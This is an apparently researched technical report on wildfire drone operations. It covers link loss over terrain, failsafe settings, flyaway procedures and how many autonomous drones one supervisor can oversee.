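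A satellite link needs an antenna with a clear view of the sky. In a ground test, Chintareddy and colleagues tilted the antenna 60 degrees to the south, and the round-trip delay rose above 800 milliseconds while capacity fell almost to zero. They then mounted it facing straight up, and ordinary banking and pitching in flight had little effect. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) reports occasional link failures at high speed on a drone flying 20 metres above the ground, perhaps because its movements disturbed the antenna's alignment.

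Cellular links have a different problem in the air because a drone's modem keeps switching between cells. Mobile networks mainly serve people on the ground, where hills and buildings hide most distant towers. A drone that climbs gets a stronger signal but also comes into view of more cells. In one hour-long flight, Chintareddy and colleagues counted 217 switches. The rate rose from 2.2 a minute near the ground to 7.1 a minute at roughly 90 to 140 metres.

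Slightly more than half of those switches shortened the round-trip time, but the worst one lengthened it by 275 milliseconds. Chintareddy and colleagues consider such a link unsuitable for time-sensitive work, including command and control. That judgement is reasonable for steering by hand but too strict for sending a waypoint or an order to land, because a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels only 5.5 metres in 275 milliseconds.

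The cellular link also dropped 0.56% of its packets, and Starlink dropped 0.69%. If these losses were independent, a command sent over both links would fail to arrive about once in 26,000 attempts. But a canyon could block both links at once, so the pair is less reliable than this calculation suggests.

Additional radios can also interfere with one another. During AURA's test preparations, a 10-watt aviation radio added for voice disrupted the drone's control link so badly that the drone could not fly. Shielding and careful cable routing helped, but interference still spoiled the aviation radio's audio in flight, and the team did much of its testing with the drone on the ground. A crew that adds a backup radio therefore has to test it with every other transmitter switched on.

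### Radio horizon and terrain

Even on flat ground, the Earth's curve eventually hides a drone from its ground station. The air bends radio waves slightly downwards, so they reach somewhat farther than light. If h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres, the usual approximation for the radio horizon is:

distance in km = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

With the station's antenna 2 metres above the ground and the drone at 120 metres, the radio horizon is 51 kilometres away, several times the range of any small fire drone. For a large drone at 1,070 metres, it is 141 kilometres away, well beyond the 50-mile (80 km) range that the coordinating group lists for Type 1 aircraft.

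Fires often burn in mountains, where a ridge can hide the drone long before the horizon does. Suppose a ridge 2 kilometres from the station rises 300 metres above it, and the drone is 5 kilometres away on the far side. The straight line from the station over the crest climbs 150 metres for every kilometre, so the drone has to be above this height:

300 m × 5 km ÷ 2 km = 750 m

If the ground under the drone is level with the station, a drone flying at 120 metres is 630 metres too low. The required height increases with distance, and at 8 kilometres the drone would need to be 1,200 metres above the station.

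Anything on the crest also raises the line of sight. Trees 20 metres tall would add 50 metres to the height the drone needs at 5 kilometres. A radio signal also needs clear space around that line, about 7 metres above this ridge at 2.4 gigahertz. Radio waves bend over obstacles, so the link may still work when the drone is slightly below the line, but a crew should not count on it.

Better positioning of the station or a relay helps much more with this problem than a more powerful transmitter, which does little. If the crew moved its station back to 4 kilometres from the ridge and the drone stayed 3 kilometres beyond the ridge, the drone would need a height of only 525 metres. A station or relay on the crest could have a line of sight down both sides, if the slopes were not too steep or uneven. NASA's portable airspace system uses a drone as a relay for the same reason.

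Terrain can also make an ordinary instruction dangerous. Suppose the drone 5 kilometres out is at 800 metres when the aerial supervisor orders it down to 600 to make room for another aircraft. After descending 50 metres, it drops behind the ridge and loses the link. The pilot can no longer see its position, confirm that it has reached 600 metres or redirect it. It would be safer to bring the drone back towards the ridge first. At 3 kilometres from the station, it needs only 450 metres of altitude to keep the link, so it could descend to 600. The supervisor probably does not know where the drone's signal ends, so the pilot has to explain this.

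### Checking the view before launch

Crews can find these shadows before take-off with a viewshed, a map of the places visible from a chosen point. The software starts with a grid of ground heights. It draws a line from the station's antenna to the drone's planned height above each square, and marks the square as hidden if the ground rises above the line at any point.

The result is valid only for the heights the crew entered. A viewshed would show the drone in the example as visible at 800 metres but hidden at 600 metres. A crew should therefore check the lowest altitude the supervisor might assign, as well as the route home. Many elevation models leave out trees, and none can predict interference from another radio.

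Crews flying large drones make this check when they choose a launch zone. For all drones, the National Wildfire Coordinating Group tells crews to survey the site on arrival and consider whether terrain or vegetation could block the link. Crews also check mobile and Wi-Fi coverage, and whether the video can reach the command post. In its notes on aerial ignition, the group warns that one drone may have difficulty reaching the far corners of a large burn, and recommends flying several from different places. If only one drone is available, moving the crew can bring those corners within reach.

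Chintareddy and colleagues found that terrain affects cellular links too. Their maps had weak spots at low altitude where the ground blocked the signal from the towers. Higher up, the drone received 15 to 20 decibels more signal power, or about 30 to 100 times as much. A phone that works at the launch site is therefore a poor guide to the drone's signal, which may be stronger overhead but disappear in the next valley.

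### Radio links at a large fire

Smoke probably weakens a drone's signal much less than a hill does, because smoke particles are tiny compared with the 12-centimetre radio waves that many drones use. Flames contain electrically charged gas that can absorb some radio energy, so a signal may weaken more when it passes through a tall flame front than when it passes above it. Neither AURA nor the study by Chintareddy and colleagues included flights near a fire, and their measurements do not cover flames, damaged towers or emergency traffic.

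Yoo and colleagues warn that the internet at a wildfire may be unavailable, slow or overloaded by the responding agencies, but they do not measure how often this happens. They interviewed 26 experts in supplying wildfire crews and identified unreliable communication in remote or rugged areas as one of the main difficulties.

When too many devices send data over a network at once, the data waits in a queue, which can delay commands as well as video. A drone's own video can add to the queue, so lowering the picture quality may help the pilot keep control, although it also makes hazards harder to recognise.

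A fire can disable a cell tower without burning it, by cutting its power supply or its connection to the rest of the network. A drone may then have an advantage over a phone on the ground, because it might be able to switch to a more distant tower. In Chintareddy and colleagues' hour-long flight, the drone detected 12 different cells at high altitude and seven near the ground. Switching would not help if neighbouring towers depended on the same power line.

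### Link options on the Skydio X10

The Skydio X10 made most of the Interior Department's own drone flights in 2025. Skydio sells it with a choice of two connection packages. The basic one is a direct radio link at 2.4 and 5 gigahertz, with a range of up to 12 kilometres in ideal conditions. The company tells pilots to keep a clear line of sight between the controller and the drone. In the example above, the ridge would block this link at 5 kilometres, less than half the advertised range.

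Skydio also offers an external radio that a crew can position separately to extend the direct link. Placed on a suitable crest, it might cover the valley beyond. The X10D version of the drone can have a radio that switches frequency bands when someone jams the signal, according to Skydio (2026). This might help against interference, but it would not let the signal pass through a mountain.

The other package adds a cellular connection. With an additional subscription, a pilot can fly the drone from a web browser, which would suit a remote operations centre. Software called Fusion sends separate video streams over the direct and cellular links and automatically switches to the stronger one. If the drone flew behind the ridge but stayed within cellular coverage, the pilot might notice little more than a change in delay.

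In 2024, Skydio promoted Fusion for emergency services that need drone coverage across a whole city, where there are many mobile towers. In a remote canyon without mobile coverage, Fusion can use only the direct radio. Neither Fusion nor the cheaper package includes a satellite link, so buying Fusion would make no difference there to whether a command reached the drone.

Federal fire agencies had not decided which backup links they needed when Sweet interviewed Dirk Giles, the Forest Service's national drone manager, around early 2025. Giles hoped research with NASA would help define the requirements, including whether drones should have satellite links. Until a drone has a link that works beyond the ridge, its crew has to launch from somewhere with a better view, use a relay or keep the drone on the near side. Otherwise the pilot will lose contact, and the drone will carry out whatever response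 the crew set before take-off.

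## What the drone does when the link is lost

Nobody can correct a drone once its control link fails, so people have to choose before launch what it will do, without knowing where it will be or which aircraft will be near it. Engineers call this pre-set response a failsafe. Many drones fly home by default, which is sensible over an empty field but can be dangerous over a fire.

### How a drone detects a lost link

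A ground station sends the drone short "heartbeat" messages even when the pilot isn't giving commands. If these messages stop for longer than a set time, the drone treats the link as lost. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* describes this method for a widely used open-source autopilot. The drone cannot detect why the messages stopped, so flying out of range has the same effect as a broken cable at the ground station.

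A drone's handheld controller may have a separate link from the ground station, with its own settings for lost contact. According to ArcSky's *X55 Public Knowledge Base*, the X55, an industrial drone, returns if it loses the handheld controller, but losing the ground station has no effect unless the pilot has changed the default. A pilot who supervises only through the ground station could therefore lose contact while the drone continues its mission.

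Waiting times vary widely between models. The defaults below come from Freefly Systems' *Flight Part 3*, DJI's Matrice 4D manual (2025), Skydio's support pages and DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*.

| Drone | Wait before the response starts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Freefly Alta X | 0.5 s | Return |
| DJI Matrice 4D | 6 s | Return, if the crew has selected it |
| Skydio X10 | 10 s | Return, hover for 30 s, land |
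| DeltaQuad (fixed-wing) | 60 s | Return |

During the wait, an X10 flown by hand stops and hovers, but one carrying out an automated task continues (Skydio, 2024). At 10 metres a second, it would fly another 100 metres of its mapping route. A fixed-wing drone that kept going for 60 seconds at 25 metres a second would cover 1.5 kilometres. With the open-source autopilot PX4, a hand-flown drone keeps following the last stick command until the timer runs out, so the timer has to be short, but a half-second timer can send a drone home because it passed behind a tree.

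The crew's own equipment can also trigger a return. In May 2026, the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Handheld Radio Interference* warned that radios within about 12 inches (30 cm) of an X10 controller could cut its connection to the drone. A pilot who holds a radio beside the controller to ask for clearance could lose the link. Heat on the fireline could also break it, because the X10's controller shuts down at 50°C.

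Some failures do not start the lost-link timer, because the drone still has a link. If DJI's FlightHub 2 software crashes during an automated flight but the radio signal is still good, the operator cannot command the Matrice 4D through the software, and the drone continues its task until its battery is low enough to trigger a return.

### The possible responses

PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* lists most of the options for a drone that has lost its link: do nothing, hold position, return, land, or end the flight. None of them is safe everywhere on a fire.

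Continuing the mission suits a mapping drone whose route briefly crosses a radio shadow. It can finish its survey line and reconnect on the other side, and anyone who has the route can predict where it will be. According to ArduPilot's *Radio Failsafe*, the software can ignore a lost controller signal during a programmed mission, and an older version of the PX4 guide lists this as the default. But the aerial supervisor can no longer redirect the drone, so if helicopters start dropping water further along its route, it will fly into their working area.

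Hovering keeps a multirotor inside the airspace that the supervisor cleared, and pilots can avoid a hovering drone more easily than a moving one. It also gives the crew time to restore the link, perhaps by walking to higher ground. But if the X10 is still hovering without a link when its battery runs low, it flies home. The crew should report both the hover and the return, because a helicopter pilot who has heard only that the drone is hovering might meet it several minutes later on its way back.

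Returning saves the drone and usually restores the link on the way, but many small drones climb before heading back. The default return height is 200 feet (61 metres) above the launch point for Skydio's X10 and 100 metres for DJI's Matrice 400 (DJI, 2025). Over level ground, both heights are inside the helicopter layer.

Over uneven ground, the climb can be much larger. Suppose a crew launches an X10 from a ridge and sends it into a canyon, where it works 200 metres below the launch point and 60 metres above the canyon floor. If the link fails, the drone climbs 261 metres, to 321 metres (about 1,050 feet) above the canyon floor. It passes through the layers used by helicopters and lead planes and reaches the one where airtankers orbit. If the supervisor had cleared it only to a lower altitude, the failsafe would take it above that limit.

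A drone launched from low ground may return too low to clear higher ground on its way back. A ridge 300 metres above the launch point is 239 metres higher than the X10's default return height. The X10's software can use its cameras to plan a path around obstacles, but Skydio (2024) warns that low light and poor visibility, which are common around a fire, can impair obstacle avoidance. If a Matrice 400's sensors cannot detect its surroundings well enough for it to plan a path, it may stop and hover at an obstacle, and without a link the pilot cannot steer it around.

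A drone can avoid some of these hazards by retracing its outward route, which it has already flown without hitting anything. The X10 has this feature, called "backtrack", but it is off by default. Retracing takes longer if the outward route was indirect, and helicopters may have moved onto it since.

A holding point is often better for a large drone, which can circle at an agreed place and altitude, above the other aircraft and within sight of its ground station, while the crew repairs the link. This works only while the drone has enough fuel, and the crew must also agree on where it will go afterwards.

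Landing immediately makes sense over a meadow or a road, but not over burning forest or firefighters. If the operators have set the X10 to land after hovering, it uses its cameras to look for a safe landing area. When it cannot navigate visually, for example in the dark without the right equipment, it descends vertically once the battery is low.

Stopping the motors keeps the drone from going much farther, but doing so automatically after a brief loss of signal would turn a minor fault into a crash.

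### How a planned return can fail

A drone may have enough battery to reach home in still air but not against the wind. Flight time is the distance divided by the drone's airspeed minus the headwind. Suppose a drone is 3 kilometres away with six minutes of battery left, and flies at 16 metres a second through the air:

still air: 3,000 m ÷ 16 m/s = 188 seconds

10 m/s headwind: 3,000 m ÷ (16 − 10) m/s = 500 seconds

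The drone has only 360 seconds of flying time, so it would come down 840 metres short, even before allowing for the climb and landing. Automatic battery warnings reduce this risk but don't remove it. DJI cautions that the Matrice 400 cannot accurately calculate the power it needs if the return altitude is very different from its current one, because the wind may be different there. On the X10, a second, lower battery warning makes the drone land where it is, and a pilot could nudge it towards a better spot only with a working link.

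A drone that loses its link returns to its stored landing point even if fire has forced the crew to leave, unless the pilot has updated that point. Skydio said in 2024 that if the pilot had not set a home point, an X10 that had been tracking a subject would return to the last place it had tracked that subject. After following a fire engine, it might land on a road instead of beside its crew.

Drones that operate from a box, or "dock", need an alternate landing site. If the Matrice 4D returns and has no connection to its dock, it hovers 5 metres above the ground until its battery is low, then flies to the alternate site. If nobody has set one, it lands where it is. Fire crews would have to check that vegetation near both sites could not burn.

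Bad satellite positioning can prevent a drone from returning. Freefly warns that its drones cannot use return mode without GPS. If GPS fails during a return, the aircraft starts to land and drifts with the wind. Descending from 120 metres at 3 metres a second takes 40 seconds, during which a wind of 5 metres a second could carry the drone 200 metres. If GPS was not available when the pilot armed the motors, the drone stores no home point, even if it gets a signal later in the flight.

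The X10 can navigate by camera when it loses GPS. If camera navigation also fails, the drone uses air pressure to hold its height but drifts sideways. If it then loses its link, it lands in place. Skydio advises pilots to descend below about 60 feet to give the cameras the best chance of recovering. A mapping drone at 400 feet is therefore probably too high to rely on camera navigation, especially above smoke.

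The pilot does not always regain control automatically when the signal is restored. The Matrice 4D continues its return flight. On Freefly's drones, moving the sticks does not interrupt a return flight by default, so the pilot has to press a flight-mode button first. A pilot who does not know this could lose several seconds pushing the stick while a helicopter approaches.

### Lost link and flyaway

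In a lost link, the drone carries out the response its crew planned. In a flyaway, the crew has not set a response or the drone is not following it. The National Interagency Fire Center's *Interagency Aviation Mishap Response Guide UAS Insert* treats a flyaway as an emergency, with these steps:

1. Warn the aerial supervisor, nearby aircraft and ground crews, and give the drone's altitude, direction and remaining battery life.
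2. Clear the affected airspace and suspend air operations there.
3. Notify the people tracking flights, and the air operations director, incident commander or dispatchers as required. If the drone is heading for controlled airspace, notify whoever controls it.
4. Wait until the drone must have run out of fuel or battery.
5. Resume air operations.
6. Search for the drone.
7. Report the event, including through SAFECOM, the US interagency system for reporting aviation safety problems.

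If the drone has injured someone or damaged other property, the report must also go to the Federal Aviation Administration.

American documents differ on when crews should start these steps. Under the National Wildfire Coordinating Group's 2024 standards, a loss of control, communication or visual contact triggers nearly the same steps. Taken literally, that would halt helicopters whenever a drone went out of its pilot's sight, even when the flight had permission to do so. The group's 2025 standard for drone pilots applies the steps specifically to a flyaway, which is more practical. The National Interagency Fire Center's guide, dated July 2022 and still on the center's page for drone pilots in August 2026, defines a flyaway separately but tells crews to act "immediately after lost link".

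At first, a crew may be unable to tell whether the drone is returning or flying away, but it can work out when the drone should be back. Suppose an X10 with default settings loses its link 1.5 kilometres from home, 40 metres above the launch height. It waits 10 seconds, climbs for about 7 and flies back in 94, so it should appear overhead after nearly two minutes. It then hovers for 30 seconds and takes about 20 more to descend. If the drone has not appeared above the landing point after two minutes, the crew should assume a flyaway.

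The supervisor needs a warning well before then. A useful first call would give the drone's last position, the altitude and route of its planned return, and its expected landing time. The supervisor could then keep aircraft off that route without stopping work on the rest of the fire.

### What waiting costs

A small drone with a full 20-minute battery could close its area for 20 minutes. If three helicopters were each dropping water there every five minutes, the fire would get 12 fewer drops. If the drone had already been flying for 12 minutes, the area would be closed for eight minutes and the fire would get about five fewer drops. The crew therefore needs to know the take-off time as well as the battery's rated endurance, and should allow for the longest time the battery might last.

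The size of the closure depends on what people know about the drone's direction. In eight minutes at 16 metres a second, it could fly 7.7 kilometres. If nobody knew its direction, it could be anywhere in a circle of 185 square kilometres, and wind could carry it farther. A last known position and heading would narrow the area considerably. FlightHub 2 displays the last recorded time and coordinates of a disconnected Matrice 4D.

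The coordinating group gives the same instruction for every drone that loses its link, which is to wait until its fuel or battery runs out. This works badly for a fixed-wing drone with ten hours of fuel, which could fly 900 kilometres at 25 metres a second. Closing the airspace for ten hours would stop crewed aircraft for longer than they usually fly in a day.

A large drone needs tracking and an agreed route. Suppose it loses its link 10 kilometres from its launch and recovery zone. At 25 metres a second, it reaches the zone in just under seven minutes, and descending 1,070 metres at 3 metres a second takes another six. If it follows the agreed route, the supervisor needs to protect that route and the landing zone for about 13 minutes, rather than close the area for ten hours.

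The supervisor also needs evidence that the drone is on that route. The transponders on contract drones help, but hills can hide a low aircraft from radar. A separate satellite tracker with its own battery would be a useful backup because it could keep reporting its position after the main link or electrical system failed. If the drone left the agreed route, controllers could move the closed area with it. Without any tracking, they would have to rely on the long wait.

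### Geofences and flight termination

A geofence can limit a flyaway if the drone's navigation still works. PX4's simplest geofence is an imaginary cylinder around the home point. If the drone crosses the side or top, the autopilot responds as the crew has chosen, such as by returning or landing. Crews can also draw more complicated areas that the drone must stay inside or keep out of. The autopilot checks the fence on board, so the check needs no control link.

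A geofence has to allow for the drone's stopping distance. A multirotor that needs 50 metres to brake will overshoot by that much if it starts braking at the line. The fence also relies on the drone's estimate of its own position, so a positioning fault that causes a flyaway could also disable the fence. A fence the crew drew before launch will not reflect a helicopter's new working area unless someone updates it.

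Fences and return settings can also conflict. If a Matrice 400 reaches an altitude limit while climbing to its return height, it stops climbing and flies home at the lower altitude. Over a fire, a ceiling meant to keep the drone below other aircraft could leave it too low to clear a ridge. A crew therefore has to check the whole return path against the fence and the terrain.

In NASA's test near Salinas, the software only checked flight plans and sounded an alarm when a drone left its airspace, so the test did not show whether an onboard geofence would turn back a faulty drone.

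Flight termination is a last resort if the drone ignores the fence. An X10 pilot can stop the motors by holding two buttons for three seconds, and Freefly's controller has a kill switch under a red cover, but both commands need a working link. PX4 can also end a flight automatically, and its termination mode can release a parachute, according to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. Automatic termination still depends on the autopilot.

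An independent termination system would have its own receiver, power supply and means of stopping the motors or opening a parachute, so it could work after both the main link and the autopilot had failed. A ridge could still block its radio signal. Designers could make the system act automatically when it loses that signal, but then a radio shadow could bring down a working drone.

A parachute reduces the force of the impact but makes the landing point harder to predict. A drone descending from 120 metres at 5 metres a second would drift 240 metres in a wind of 10 metres a second. It might miss the crew below but land on the unburned side of the fireline.

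### Avoiding other aircraft without a pilot

A drone that can avoid trees may not be able to avoid helicopters. Skydio states that the X10 does not avoid moving objects, and DJI warns that the Matrice 400's laser and radar sensors may miss fast-moving objects. An X10 that loses its link and flies home therefore depends on other pilots to stay clear of it.

The Matrice 400 can receive ADS-B position broadcasts from crewed aircraft within 10 kilometres. Its AirSense feature calculates collision risk and displays a warning in the pilot's app. But AirSense does not steer the drone away, and a pilot without a control link cannot act on the warning.

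Terrain can also remove most of the warning time. A helicopter at 120 knots and a drone at 16 metres a second, flying straight towards each other, close at about 78 metres a second. Detection at 10 kilometres gives 128 seconds of warning. If a ridge blocks the broadcast until they are 1 kilometre apart, the warning falls to 13 seconds. An aircraft without a working ADS-B transmitter produces no warning.

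To avoid other aircraft without a command, a drone would have to detect the conflict, choose a manoeuvre and carry it out. Choosing a manoeuvre is difficult near a fire because other aircraft may be working both above and below the drone. The manufacturers' warnings describe the limits of their sensors but give no measured success rate for avoiding aircraft over a fire.

### Settings for each flight

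The safest response depends on the mission. A small drone working in a clear, quiet division might return at a height the supervisor has approved. One in a narrow canyon under helicopters might do better to hover briefly and then land, if there is safe ground below. The crew should request a clearance that covers the lost-link response as well as the mission, and request a new one if that response changes.

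The Interior Department's radio bulletin tells X10 crews to set and review their return settings before each flight and to discuss lost-link procedures in the briefing. Crews cannot rely on remembered defaults, because manufacturers change them. The X10 guide from Skydio (2023) lists a default climb of 65 feet above the drone's current altitude and a return speed of 22 miles an hour. Skydio's current support page lists a climb to 200 feet above the launch point and a return speed of 36 miles an hour. A pilot who remembered the old defaults could give the aerial supervisor the wrong altitude and arrival time.

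## One supervisor for several drones

Fire agencies have mostly given each drone its own pilot. But *California Fire Department Orders Autonomous Firefighting Drones* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the San Bernardino County Fire Protection District in California has ordered a system that would let one pilot supervise five drones from 2027. The pilot's ability to stop a drone in time would depend on how often the drones need attention and how long each intervention takes.

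### The fan-out formula

Neglect time is how long a drone runs acceptably while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long each intervention takes, including the time to look at the drone's situation and decide what to do. Researchers combine the two to estimate how many drones one person can handle, a number they call fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each drone can run alone for 120 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of attention (its interaction time), one supervisor can handle five drones. While the first drone runs alone, the supervisor can spend 30 seconds on each of the other four, then return to it.

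The idea goes back to work by Olsen and Wood, summarised in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). They asked people to assign goals to simulated robots in a search task, and found that adding robots beyond about eight brought little benefit. They suspected that this plateau depended heavily on the task. Their version of the formula divides a robot's autonomous time by its interaction time, without adding one. The two versions agree if the autonomous time runs from the start of one intervention to the start of the next, since 150 ÷ 30 is also five.

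Five drones is the maximum, because five interventions of 30 seconds fill the whole 150-second cycle and leave the supervisor no time to answer the radio. If the supervisor also needs 10 seconds to recall what each drone was doing, each drone takes 40 seconds and the cycle lengthens to 160. If the supervisor spends a quarter of that cycle talking to other people, 120 seconds remain, which is enough for three drones.

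Neglect time also changes during a flight. A drone mapping quiet forest might run for ten minutes without help, but near working helicopters the supervisor might need to check it every minute. With 60 seconds of neglect time and 40 seconds of interaction time, the formula gives 2.5 drones per supervisor.

### When several drones need attention at once

The formula assumes that the drones take turns. Real drones need help at irregular moments. If five drones each need attention 20% of the time, independently of one another, the chances at any moment are:

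no drone needs attention: 0.8⁵ = 33%

exactly one does: 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 41%

two or more do: 100% − 33% − 41% = 26%

The odds are worse once one drone has run into trouble, because the chance that at least one of the other four also needs attention is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

Even this is optimistic, because a drone that has to wait still needs attention, which makes overlaps more common. The table estimates the wait using a standard queueing model in which neglect times vary randomly around an average of 120 seconds, interaction times vary randomly around an average of 30 seconds, and the supervisor helps the drones in the order they need it. The last column shows how far a drone would fly during the average wait at 20 metres a second.

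| Drones | Supervisor busy | Average wait for attention | Distance flown while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% of the time | 6 s | 120 m |
| 3 | 55% | 14 s | 280 m |
| 4 | 69% | 24 s | 480 m |
| 5 | 80% | 37 s | 750 m |
| 8 | 97% | 98 s | 1,950 m |

The supervisor of five drones is idle for a fifth of the time, yet a drone that needs help waits 37 seconds on average, longer than the intervention itself takes. The idle time comes when no drone needs help, so it can't be used when several need help at once. The average wait is also longer than the 30 seconds that a voice relay might add to an override.

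A supervisor who can recognise an emergency will deal with it first, so the most urgent override need not wait 37 seconds. But a person or system has to identify the emergency, and switching to it leaves the problem the supervisor was handling on another drone unresolved.

A wind shift, a lost relay or an approaching helicopter affects all five drones together, so the independence assumption fails when the supervisor most needs it to hold. In the example where a helicopter crew calls from 12 nautical miles away, a single drone lands 140 seconds before the helicopter arrives. If the drone pilot has five drones at the same distance and turns them back at 30-second intervals, the last one starts back two minutes after the first and lands 20 seconds before the helicopter.

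A single command to the whole team would remove the two-minute delay, but it could also send five drones to the same landing area at the same height. To prevent this, the crew would need to give each drone its own return altitude or landing point before take-off. An order to hover carries less of this risk if the drones are already well apart and out of the helicopter's way.

### Experiments on attention and awareness

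Measured values of fan-out can be much lower than five. In *Plan or not* (2014), a study of remote search and rescue, people worked with a robot while answering puzzle questions. Fan-out was 2.30 when the robot could plan for itself and 1.66 when it could not. Fan-out is one divided by the share of a person's time that each robot takes, so the robot took about 43% of the person's time with planning and about 60% without it. Even with planning, three robots would need more time than one person has.

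*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) had an operator guide robots as they pushed through cluttered objects. It compared 40 runs in which the operator guided one robot with 10 in which the operator guided four at once. Guiding four at once could cut the operator's maximum time for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25. But the system waited an average of 15 seconds for the operator's input, planning took slightly longer and the robots succeeded somewhat less often. A robot on a workbench can wait safely, but a fixed-wing drone flying at 25 metres a second would travel 375 metres in those 15 seconds.

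A supervisor also has to know what each drone is doing. Researchers divide this situational awareness into three levels: perceiving what matters, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. For a fire drone, these might mean seeing where it is, realising it is heading for the helicopters' area, and working out when it will arrive. A supervisor who reaches only the first level intervenes late. According to *FleetScape* (2026), which proposes a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, larger fleets can raise workload and reduce awareness. Many current displays make this worse by spreading the information over separate camera pictures, status panels and flat maps, which the supervisor has to combine mentally.

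*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) measured what people knew about a swarm and what they felt they knew. Perception and anticipation both mattered for how well people did the task. People also improved with repeated attempts, so a supervisor's first few flights with a team of drones are a poor guide to later performance and probably a bad time to work near crewed aircraft.

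Drones seem to be harder to supervise than ground vehicles. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) compared the two under hazardous conditions, using questionnaires in which participants rated their own awareness and workload. Participants reported lower awareness and higher workload when supervising aerial vehicles. They had as much attention to give as with ground vehicles, but the task required more of it and they understood less of what was happening. Signals that people could feel, such as vibration, improved awareness compared with a visual display alone and did not add to the workload. A fire crew might benefit from a controller that vibrates when a drone needs help, although self-ratings do not measure how much time it would save.

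### Over-reliance and late intervention

People tend to check automation less when it has been working well, especially if they have other things to do. Human-factors researchers call this complacency. People may also accept the automation's judgement when what they can see contradicts it, which is called automation bias. Both lead people to override a drone late or not at all.

Supervising five drones encourages complacency because it leaves so little time to look for problems the software hasn't reported. In the queueing example, the supervisor is free 20% of the time, which is 2.4 seconds a minute for each drone if shared equally. If a drone misidentifies its target and raises no alarm, the supervisor probably won't find out until after the drop.

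Software that announces an action and goes ahead unless a person objects becomes riskier as one supervisor takes on more drones. Ten seconds to object may be enough with one drone, but with five drones and the waits in the table, about 59% of these warnings would expire before the supervisor had looked at them. Most actions would then go ahead without human supervision, even though the system would appear to have it.

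It is safer for a drone to wait for approval before an action that nobody can undo, such as dropping water or retardant. The drone can hover until the supervisor answers, though hovering uses battery. For routine steps, such as moving to the next waypoint, constant requests for approval would take up the supervisor's attention, and the supervisor might get used to pressing "yes" without looking. A sensible arrangement would let the software fly the route but require a person to approve each drop, with a picture of the target on the screen, because a person can look like a fire on a thermal camera.

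Better software can lengthen neglect time by taking over decisions that a supervisor would otherwise have to make. Niu and Notomista (2026), in *Safe and Energy-Aware Decentralized PDE-Constrained Optimization-Based Control of Multi-UAVs*, describe a controller for a team of small drones that carry water to a fire and go back to recharge. It steers them towards places within a chosen temperature band, usually near the fire's edge, and treats anything hotter as a no-fly area. It also keeps each drone within this limit:

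remaining energy − safety reserve − energy needed to reach a charger ≥ 0

The controller is allowed to fall short of its firefighting goal but not to break the temperature or energy limits. In the version for large teams, each drone uses information only about nearby drones and allows for the worst movement they might make. Niu and Notomista tested the controller in simulations and on real quadcopters.

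This would spare a supervisor from watching five batteries, but a human order can conflict with the energy limit. A drone with just enough charge to return to its charger won't make it back if it obeys the aerial supervisor's order to hover for two minutes. Someone has to decide beforehand whether the software should obey, refuse or warn the pilot. The no-fly area in this controller depends only on temperature, so a team flying near helicopters would need another limit to keep the drones away from them.

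### Drones that fight fires

Several systems now go beyond mapping and try to put fires out. The most detailed accounts are Zander's report from Aspen, Ryan's report on San Bernardino County, *Fire Swarm 2* (Magill, 2025) on a demonstration in Texas, and *Finals Testing Recap* (XPRIZE, 2026) on a competition in Alaska. The table compares these systems with the Black Hawk helicopter that Rain and Sikorsky have demonstrated.

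| System | What people decide | What the software chooses | How people can stop it | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seneca drones in Aspen | Where to send the drones | Angle and speed of the spray | Through the pilot, whom observers can alert | Prescribed burns in California |
| San Bernardino County's order | One pilot supervises five drones | Coordination of the flights | Ryan gives no procedure | Not yet in service |
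| Fire Swarm 2, Texas | The incident commander's plan | Routes, timing and separation | Magill gives no stop command for the drones | Simulated fire |
| Rain and Sikorsky's Black Hawk | The mission, entered on a tablet | How to fly it, find the fire and drop water | Safety pilots on board | Test fire |
| XPRIZE finals, Alaska | The set-up before the test | Detection, dispatch and drops | XPRIZE gives no procedure | Controlled fires |

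None of the five has a reported success on an uncontrolled wildfire. The stopping methods are also poorly documented. A fire agency would need to know how long it takes to halt one drone or all of them, and what happens to a drop that has already begun.

The Black Hawk has the clearest way to override automation because its safety pilots can take the controls without a radio link, but this does not show how well a person on the ground could override the helicopter. It also uses two pilots to watch one aircraft, which requires more people than it saves. Forrest (2025) reports in *Automatic Response* that the companies gave a demonstration in Southern California in May 2025. Ryan reports that Sikorsky and CAL FIRE are developing autonomous functions for the S-70i Firehawk, a related firefighting helicopter.

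### Seneca in Aspen and San Bernardino

Seneca, a Californian company, builds a four-armed drone that measures about 10 by 12 feet and is meant to fly in a team of five. As a drone hovers over a fire, its sensors measure the distance and the wind, and the software aims the spray. In the training session Zander watched in August 2026, a volunteer firefighter controlled a drone while colleagues followed on a tablet. Andy Fisher, deputy chief of the Aspen Fire Protection District in Colorado, told Zander that his 12-year-old could fly one, but the ease of flying one drone is weak evidence that a person can supervise five.

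In late October, the Federal Aviation Administration gave Aspen limited permission to fly its drones. They may fly up to 200 feet high within Pitkin County but must stay away from populated areas, and someone must be able to see them at all times. To send a drone over a ridge, the department would have to post an observer on the summit or the far side who can talk to the pilot. A five-drone team working over rugged ground might therefore have one pilot and several observers. The observers would reduce the saving in staff, but they could notice a helicopter while the pilot is looking at a screen.

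San Bernardino County's system includes five drones, a towable ground station and software that coordinates the flights. The county expects deliveries in the first half of 2027 and wants to start before the fire season peaks. In December 2025, the county demonstrated Seneca's Argo-1, which uses thermal imaging and automated targeting. Neither Zander nor Ryan says whether a person must approve each drop, which would largely determine how much attention five drones need. The order announcement also doesn't cover which federal approvals the county would need to fly several drones at once, or how it would coordinate them with crewed aircraft.

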